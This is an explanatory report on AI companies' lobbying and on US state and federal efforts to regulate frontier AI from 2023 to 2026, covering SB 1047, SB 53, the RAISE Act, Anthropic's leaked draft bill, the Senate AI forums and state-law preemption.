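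Data-centre companies have sought similar help with energy regulation. A former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, before the operator of the largest American power market. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that lobbying disclosures don't cover this work.

These examples show that the practice is common and involves both parties, but not what the companies get for their money. A former aide may be able to get a meeting that others can't, or may simply know how a committee works and which provisions have a chance of passing. Both are useful whether a company wants a bill passed or stopped.

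### What the reports leave out

A company's total lobbying spending reveals little about its lobbying on AI policy. Google's report for the last quarter of 2025, for example, covers $3.35 million in spending and at least 17 subject areas, including advertising, immigration, taxes, forests and the war in Ukraine. The bills listed include the AI Foundation Model and Transparency Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, along with dozens on children's online safety. The report doesn't break down the spending or give Google's positions on the bills.

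The growth in the newer companies' spending is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's first-quarter report for 2026 listed military procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", all central to its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Anthropic may have spent more mainly because of these conflicts. OpenAI's report for the same quarter listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reported that Anthropic had also hired a lobbying firm that mostly serves health-care clients. Anthropic launched a health-care product shortly after the hire.

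The lobbying reports also leave out some spending. Forbes Tate advises TurbineOne, a defence AI company, on its messaging but isn't registered to lobby for it, so the firm's fees don't appear. Donations to campaigns and to the president's ballroom aren't included either.

The reports also do not show what the money achieved. Issue One writes that the spending "paid off", citing Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Issue One's eight companies spent $36 million in the first half of 2025, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that several of them wanted. Companies may also be spending more because they expect stricter rules. POGO noted that the record third quarter of 2026 came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

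### Groups that want regulation

Advocacy groups that want AI rules spend much less on lobbying than the large companies. Truthout reports that groups focused on AI governance typically spend in the low six figures or less a year. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on algorithmic bias and surveillance, is one of the largest spenders, at $1.8 million in 2025, but Meta spent more than 14 times as much. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund reported $50,000. These totals also include lobbying on subjects other than AI, of which civil-rights organisations have many. Tax law limits how much charities may lobby, so some groups instead spend their money on research and public campaigns, which don't appear in lobbying reports.

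Some music industry groups that pay lobbyists want enforceable limits on AI companies, though over copyright rather than safety. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 as it sought to protect music from unlicensed use by AI developers. An association of songwriters and music publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

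Anthropic supports some binding duties for frontier developers like itself. It spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, well above the Leadership Conference's total. Although much of that money went to the company's other business in Washington, Anthropic may still have spent more on lobbying for frontier safety rules than any of the independent groups that want them.

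## What have AI companies asked lawmakers for?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that companies met them. Altman wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

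OpenAI asked for much less regulation over the next two years. In July 2024 it endorsed three Senate bills that would have established the government's AI safety institute in law and supported education and shared computing for researchers. None of them would have imposed a safety duty on developers. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring developers to get approval in advance would be disastrous.

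In 2026 Altman moved back towards his first position. In July, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). This is close to the licence he proposed in 2023, although "shared limits" could also be set by a treaty or an agreement between companies.

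Altman may have changed his mind as the technology and its risks changed. He may also have asked each time for what his audience wanted, since the Trump administration of early 2025 was hostile to new rules and the public mood of late 2026 was not. General statements can't settle which explanation is right, because a company risks little by making them. Companies' positions on bills are better evidence, and the best-documented ones concern state bills, where companies had to respond in writing to an exact text.

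### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

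OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that such risks were a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta objected that developers who publish a model's weights can't control what other people do with them, so the threat of liability would discourage open releases. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. Altman had asked for a federal agency, not a Californian one, so OpenAI was technically consistent. But Congress was not close to creating that agency, and the bills OpenAI had just endorsed wouldn't have created it.

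Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred and dropped a planned state office for frontier models. In August Wiener dropped the office, limited lawsuits brought before a catastrophe, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, publicly supported the bill.

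This is unusually clear evidence that a company influenced a bill's text, since the written requests came first and matching amendments followed. Safety advocates thought Anthropic was weakening the bill. Amodei gave a different account in a post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries the full post in Chinese translation. He says Anthropic, then a company of 500 people, concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all of them detested it. He says he drafted several alternative designs and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to get other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic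 to oppose the bill outright.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Anthropic's concessions had failed to make its rivals neutral or to get the bill signed. Amodei still believes the original bill had no chance of becoming law, which is plausible given that Newsom rejected a milder version. He also claims that safety advocates helped create a lasting anti-regulation coalition by pushing too strong a bill. That is harder to check, because investors in AI had reasons to organise against regulation whatever Wiener proposed.

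### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out most of the provisions the companies had opposed. Meanwhile, New York's legislature was considering the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments made it similar to California's law.

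| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

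Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to Amodei, the company had drafted a stronger version earlier, but the bill's author had to compromise to move one more large AI company to at least a neutral position. One version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final text doesn't. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection, as Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

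In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed either the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law includes a narrower provision, under which California may accept a federal standard in place of its own incident reports. It is unclear whether OpenAI's letter led to this provision, because lawmakers commonly write similar ones to avoid duplicate paperwork.

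In New York, technology trade groups urged Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Anthropic didn't join them, but its co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Hochul's changes removed the release ban and cut the fines by 90%, which is roughly what the industry wanted short of a veto. She also had her own reason to copy California's rules, since two large states with the same rules would be harder to accuse of creating a patchwork of state laws. After she signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked Congress to pass a national one.

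In both states, the companies accepted a requirement to publish plans they write themselves. The provisions that were dropped would have let someone else judge those plans or hold back a model's release.

The companies have since moved further apart. Amodei says that SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic helped pass the country's strongest law in Illinois. The Massachusetts proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. By then, OpenAI had long been asking for independent evaluation in general, beginning with Altman's testimony.

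### Anthropic's leaked bill

In mid-2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation alongside an essay by its chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework went beyond disclosure to include testing, audits and a government power to block models. Some congressional offices asked how this would look in legal language, and Anthropic gave a few of them a draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

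Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The company under evaluation could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

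Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Congress already had before it, and found it weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes three main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
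- The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the text didn't mention the harm from leaving the model available.
- The draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Since the department could never set new standards, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

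Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the preemption language would change so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in ensuring that laboratories can shut down their models. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and agreed that they should probably be revisited. He defended involving the courts in blocking decisions as a guard against abuse, but said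 the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power to block. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to Cimino's comparison of the procedure to the one for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He replied that those are ordinary dangers, and that even for an unsafe workplace the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He said some AI accidents may be irreversible, so the government needs to stop the model before arguing the case.

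Amodei later went further than Cimino. He took responsibility for two errors, packaging the text as if it were a complete bill and making its preemption too broad, and said he hadn't read the text. But he defended the role of courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block releases never has to develop a rigorous process, so in practice it may approve models with little scrutiny, whereas an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge may be stricter. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but not for having the judge ignore the department's expertise or hear about only one side of the harm.

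Hashim suspects a simpler motive. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which gave the company good reason to want the department's powers kept small. A draft written for private use is also better evidence than an essay of what a company would settle for. But Anthropic quickly changed its position. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* that by the end of October the company had told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. The leaked draft would have barred states from doing this.

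### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

On 30 November, the day of Altman and Brockman's memo, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their own models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside the laboratories, with access like that of employees.
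4. A company must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. The government must be able to block training or a release on safety grounds.

A week later, in the post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. This differs from the leaked draft on the point that had angered advocates most. Amodei nonetheless maintains that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it says in public, that the draft was meant to match the company's published framework, and that its overbroad preemption was the result of poor execution.

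*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI czar who still advised President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. He had been making this charge for more than a year, and in October 2025 had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, and that they didn't need a government approval system (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

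Sacks's most specific complaint was about the leaked draft, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks, a venture capitalist, has an interest in start-ups, as Anthropic does in its own position, but his objection is sound. Computation gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and smaller companies over time unless the law also exempts firms with low revenue or lets an agency raise the threshold.

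### Blocking rules or shutting out rivals?

Many safety advocates and consumer groups accuse AI companies of blocking rules, but Sacks and other investors say the leading companies want them because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

SB 1047 should have appealed to the leading companies if they had wanted a barrier to entry. It would have imposed audits and legal risk on every frontier developer, and Google and Meta could have paid for compliance far more easily than a newcomer. They fought it anyway, and the most supportive of the main developers was one of the smallest. The bill also exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and a company that can afford to spend that much on training can afford an auditor. Vipra and Korinek warn that established developers may use lobbying to deter new ones, but they found that barriers at the frontier are high even without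 it. They expect much more competition among models behind the frontier, so a barrier would do the most damage there. The low threshold in Anthropic's draft therefore matters more than the cost of its audits.

The technology industry's history also counts against the barrier theory. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He says they have more often turned existing rules to their advantage, as Amazon did by growing in ways that antitrust law didn't catch. That is his only example, and there are exceptions. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Congress make online platforms' legal immunity depend on having systems to remove illegal content, which Facebook already had and many smaller sites did not. Ball still considers capture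 a risk. He expects regulators to defer to companies that know more than they do, and he expects professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers and doctors, to use a central AI regulator to slow the technology down. Either could happen to the agency that Altman proposed, even if he was sincere.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge. In 2024 it was a small company supporting a bill that its larger rivals opposed, so self-interest explains little of that support. By 2026 it was one of the leaders, and mandatory audits and embedded evaluators would cost it a smaller share of its income than they would cost a challenger. The waiting period would slow the leaders and give their competitors time to catch up if it applied only to the strongest models, but it could protect the leaders' advantage if it applied to every developer. The rule's design would therefore be better evidence of whether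 it favors Anthropic than Amodei's or Sacks's description of it.

The accusation that companies block rules fits Google, Meta and OpenAI better, at least up to 2025. All three opposed SB 1047, and both later state laws lost their strictest provisions while the industry was lobbying against them. But this accusation is also too simple, because the companies accepted SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development in September 2026, even if it reduced growth, though a general endorsement doesn't commit a company to support any particular bill.

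Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge offer another explanation in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that companies can use the language and tools of safety to weaken oversight. By publishing evaluations and benchmarks, for example, a company can steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. It needn't oppose regulation in public, because it can ask for a law that adopts its own methods. SB 53 partly fits this description, because developers choose what goes into their safety plans, though the state can now fine them for not following them. The leaked draft fits it better, with its self-certified evaluators and its ban on federal standards. The argument works less well for the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic supported against its rivals, or for a law that would let the government stop a company's training run, which Anthropic has now publicly requested. Its promised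 amendments to federal bills will show how much of that power it wants the government to have.

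## Why did the Senate's effort of 2023 and 2024 produce no law?

In June 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer promised to speed up AI legislation by bringing experts directly to senators, because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough. Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich joined him in a working group. The four held nine closed forums that autumn and published a roadmap in May 2024. When the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, the full Senate had not voted on any proposal to impose binding rules on the developers of frontier models.

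### Nine closed forums

The first AI Insight Forum met on 13 September 2023. More than 65 senators came to hear guests including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but the senators couldn't ask questions and the press couldn't attend. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reported that every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI. Some wanted a new agency to do it, while others preferred to use existing ones.

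Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". More than 70 artists who use generative AI complained to Schumer that the conversation was mostly among companies, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). Schumer replied that the group was balanced and included ethicists, academics, and labour and civil rights organisations.

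The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later published its guest lists. They have 174 entries for 169 people, since five people attended twice. Sorting the entries by the employer listed gives this breakdown:

| Type of guest | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, consultancies and investors | 67 | 39% |
| Think tanks, advocacy groups and other nonprofits | 55 | 32% |
| Universities and research institutes | 20 | 11% |
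| Labour unions | 16 | 9% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 5% |
| Current and former officials, and others | 7 | 4% |

The categories are rough. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, counts as a think-tank guest, and the companies include Mastercard and Sony Music. *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024), a critical report by Friends of the Earth and a dozen other groups, gives the technology industry's share as 41 per cent, close to these figures.

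Business was the largest group but not a majority. It had a larger share at the first forum, which got the most attention. Of the 31 people listed there, 16 came from companies, if Bill Gates is counted under Microsoft, and three more came from trade associations. Attendance also doesn't measure influence. At the ninth forum, on national security, Schumer put his opening questions to Schmidt, who asked for more government money to develop military AI. According to Miller, the guests hardly discussed the risks of that spending.

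The eighth forum dealt with extreme risks, the dangers that a frontier law would address. Only two of its 17 guests worked for frontier developers: Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. Schumer began by asking everyone how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Most senators had stopped coming by this session. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists just two who attended any part of it.

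### The $32 billion roadmap

The working group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. It asked Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, as the National Security Commission had proposed, and to use emergency funding until regular budgets reached that level.

The roadmap was much vaguer about rules. It encouraged committees to consider regulating AI systems according to what they can do, and to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. It called on companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards. It mentioned six bills favourably, on subjects such as shared computing for researchers, labour statistics and small-business loans, but none would have imposed a safety duty on frontier developers.

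Industry groups welcomed the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that many of its more than 80 recommendations matched what the Chamber had long wanted. In *Schumer Releases AI Policy Roadmap* (2024), Chamber of Progress called it thoughtful and noted that it left details on copyright and licensing to the committees.

Most civil society groups were disappointed by the roadmap or condemned it, according to the reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had attended the second forum, wrote that the roadmap's loudest supporters were those who gained most from inaction. Kak and Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation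 into a process dominated by companies. Many of these critics worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and jobs. They wanted binding rules, but few were asking for rules specifically on frontier models.

Schumer replied that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he defended the roadmap as balanced. He said that innovation had to include ways of limiting AI's harms, and that he hoped to pass some laws by the end of the year. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that he had already ruled out waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan". He wanted each committee to move its own bills when they were ready.

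The forums took up the autumn of 2023, and the roadmap followed five months after the last one, leaving less than eight months of the Congress. Some committee chairs may have waited for the majority leader to finish, as Rounds suggested when he said after the last forum that it was "now" time for the committees to step in. But committees were free to hold hearings and write bills throughout, and several did. The claim that Schumer or the companies intended the delay is an inference. Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the working group, offered a simpler explanation, telling Roll Call that senators were unlikely to advance specific legislation in an election year when voters cared most about inflation and the economy.

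Congress never provided the $32 billion in the proposal that companies had praised, which is also evidence against the view that industry got what it wanted. Support for the spending was not limited to industry. According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, everyone at the second forum supported spending at that level, and the guests included the head of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and a representative of the country's main union federation.

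### Two plans to license frontier models

The most demanding proposals came from outside the working group. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Judiciary subcommittee where Altman had asked for licensing in May 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* lists Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent computer scientist worried about losing control of AI, among the witnesses at the subcommittee's second hearing.

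In September 2023 the two senators published a framework that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the body could audit companies that applied for a licence, and people harmed by AI could sue. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) adds that licensed developers would have to manage their risks, and that the framework would limit exports of AI technology to adversaries.

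Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*. But the senators never introduced a licensing bill in that Congress, so no committee chair or party leader had one to block.

Companies were divided over the idea. Microsoft's Brad Smith welcomed the framework when he testified to the subcommittee that month, while IBM had opposed a new agency in May. At the second Insight Forum, some guests argued for a federal agency to license AI, and others objected. VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* quotes one company's representative, who was "heartened" by the objections because he feared that licensing would leave five or six companies in control of the technology. These arguments are unlikely to have persuaded Blumenthal and Hawley to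 hold back a bill, since both kept calling for strict rules and proposed a mandatory testing programme in 2025.

The pair did introduce a narrower bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have clarified that the law doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over what their generative AI produces. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, warning that the bill would hold back American AI. This is one of the few occasions in the 118th Congress when a named senator publicly stopped a bill that would have exposed AI developers to more liability. Because a single objection was enough, it is weak evidence of how the Senate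 would have voted.

The second licensing plan came from Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King. They sent it to the working group's leaders in April 2024. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes it as the first congressional framework devoted only to extreme risks, by which the senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would apply to only the most advanced future models, trained with an enormous amount of computing power, according to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. The plan had three parts:

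- Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of advanced computing hardware would have to report it and check who their customers were.
- Developers would have to notify the government when they trained a covered model, and protect the model from theft.
- Developers would need a licence before releasing the model. The licence could allow anything from open publication to use by a few vetted customers, depending on the risk.

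The senators left open whether an existing department or a new agency should run the system. The roadmap published a month later included neither licensing plan. In it, Schumer and his colleagues asked committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when tests before release should be compulsory, which postponed the question that Romney's group had tried to answer. They gave no specific reason for leaving out the Romney group's plan. The roadmap was meant to contain only areas of consensus, so both Republicans in the working group would have had to agree to include it. Companies may have argued against it in private, but neither the roadmap nor the forums' published summaries show that they did.

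### The Commerce Committee's bills

On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Democrat Maria Cantwell, approved a batch of AI bills. These were the most important:

| Bill | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law; support voluntary standards and testing | No vote in the full Senate |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Make companies assess and report risks when they use AI for high-stakes purposes, such as running critical infrastructure | No vote in the full Senate |
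| VET AI Act | Create voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems | No vote in the full Senate |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data | No vote in the full Senate |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Make platforms remove intimate images published without consent | Passed the Senate in December; no vote in the House until 2025 |

The committee had not approved a licensing system for frontier models or a duty to test them. The duties in the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act depended on how a company used AI rather than on how capable its model was. John Thune, a powerful Republican who became Senate majority leader in January 2025, sponsored the bill, but Schumer never scheduled it for a vote.

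In March 2024 Cruz and Phil Gramm, a former senator, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that President Biden's executive order would restrain AI, and that the internet had flourished because the government regulated it lightly in the 1990s. At the July meeting the committee added an amendment by Cruz to the Future of AI Innovation Act. The amendment would have stopped federal agencies from requiring that AI be designed to prevent unequal effects on different groups. Republicans considered such requirements an attempt to impose "woke" views on AI. Many Democrats regarded preventing such effects as a central purpose of AI policy, so the amendment probably made the bill harder to pass.

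Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which imposes binding duties, but he opposed broad supervision of AI development. He cited the need for innovation and his distrust of the Biden administration. These reasons overlap with those many companies gave, but he also opposed measures that large AI companies supported.

The Senate Rules Committee had moved faster, approving three bills on AI in elections in May. One would have banned deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, and another would have required labels on political advertisements made with AI. Microsoft had endorsed the ban the previous November, according to Miller, and Schumer supported all three bills. On the day the Commerce Committee met, Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to pass the ban and the labelling bill by unanimous consent. Republican Bill Hagerty objected, blocking both, and argued that they threatened free speech.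 Microsoft's endorsement and Hagerty's stated reason don't fit the idea that industry stopped the bills.

### House Republicans and the AI Safety Institute

Any Senate bill also had to pass the Republican-controlled House. Schumer said in May that he planned to meet Speaker Mike Johnson to coordinate the two chambers' work. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February to study AI. Johnson said it should encourage innovation and consider what guardrails might be needed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was more openly sceptical, saying that summer that he didn't want government to get in the way of the innovation that had made American technology companies dominant.

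Some House Republicans were willing to legislate on AI, however. In September 2024 the House Science Committee, which they controlled, approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force. It would have established a centre for AI reliability at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to do much the same work as the AI Safety Institute.

The Commerce Department had created the institute after Biden's executive order of October 2023. It studied ways of testing advanced models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before release. But Congress had not established it in law, so the next president could close it. A law would have made it harder to close without giving it any power to compel a developer.

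AI companies wanted that law. OpenAI endorsed the Senate bill in July, and in October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter urging Congress to pass a version of it by the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council helped organise the letter. By then committees in both chambers had approved a bill, and Congress still had two must-pass bills to consider.

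Neither the defence act nor the spending act of December 2024 included the institute. Negotiators settled both texts in private, so no vote shows who kept it out. Republican opposition is the most likely reason. Donald Trump had won the election in November after promising to repeal Biden's executive order, and Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee. That November, Cruz also asked the attorney general to investigate whether a British AI policy group had broken the law on foreign agents, and complained that European governments were trying to shape American AI rules. Republicans who disliked the institute could wait until January, when they would control both chambers. This explanation rests on Republicans' incentives and public statements, not on a record of the negotiations.

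The failure of the institute bill is strong evidence that AI companies did not decide which bills passed. The companies jointly and publicly asked for it, and it had support in both parties, but it still died. They may not have tried very hard, because a voluntary institute mattered less to them than avoiding compulsory rules. Stopping a bill also takes less influence than passing one, but the companies never had to stop a licensing bill in this Congress, so this episode can't show whether they would have succeeded.

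Some measures failed that December for reasons unrelated to AI. The first version of the spending bill was more than 1,500 pages long and included the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Senate had just passed without opposition. Musk and Trump attacked the package as bloated, Republican leaders withdrew it, and Congress passed a much shorter bill that omitted the act.

The House task force published its report on 17 December, with 89 recommendations. It favoured acting step by step and relying on the agencies that already supervise particular industries. It didn't propose licensing or a central AI regulator. The report was meant to guide later legislation and appeared too late for the 118th Congress to act on it.

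That same week Romney and his colleagues turned their framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have placed binding duties on developers and set up an office in the Commerce Department to review the safeguards of frontier models before release. The bill had Republican and Democratic sponsors, but they introduced it eight months after the framework and about two weeks before the Congress ended. It lapsed without a hearing, and Romney retired from the Senate.

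## Why has Congress not agreed on overriding state AI laws?

In most disputes over frontier AI, companies that disliked a proposal got what they wanted if Congress did nothing. Preemption reverses this, because state laws stay in force until Congress overrides them. Since 2025 the White House, Republican leaders and much of the AI industry have wanted Congress to do so, but by early December 2026 it had not.

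### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package at the centre of President Trump's agenda. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like any other technology, and it contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

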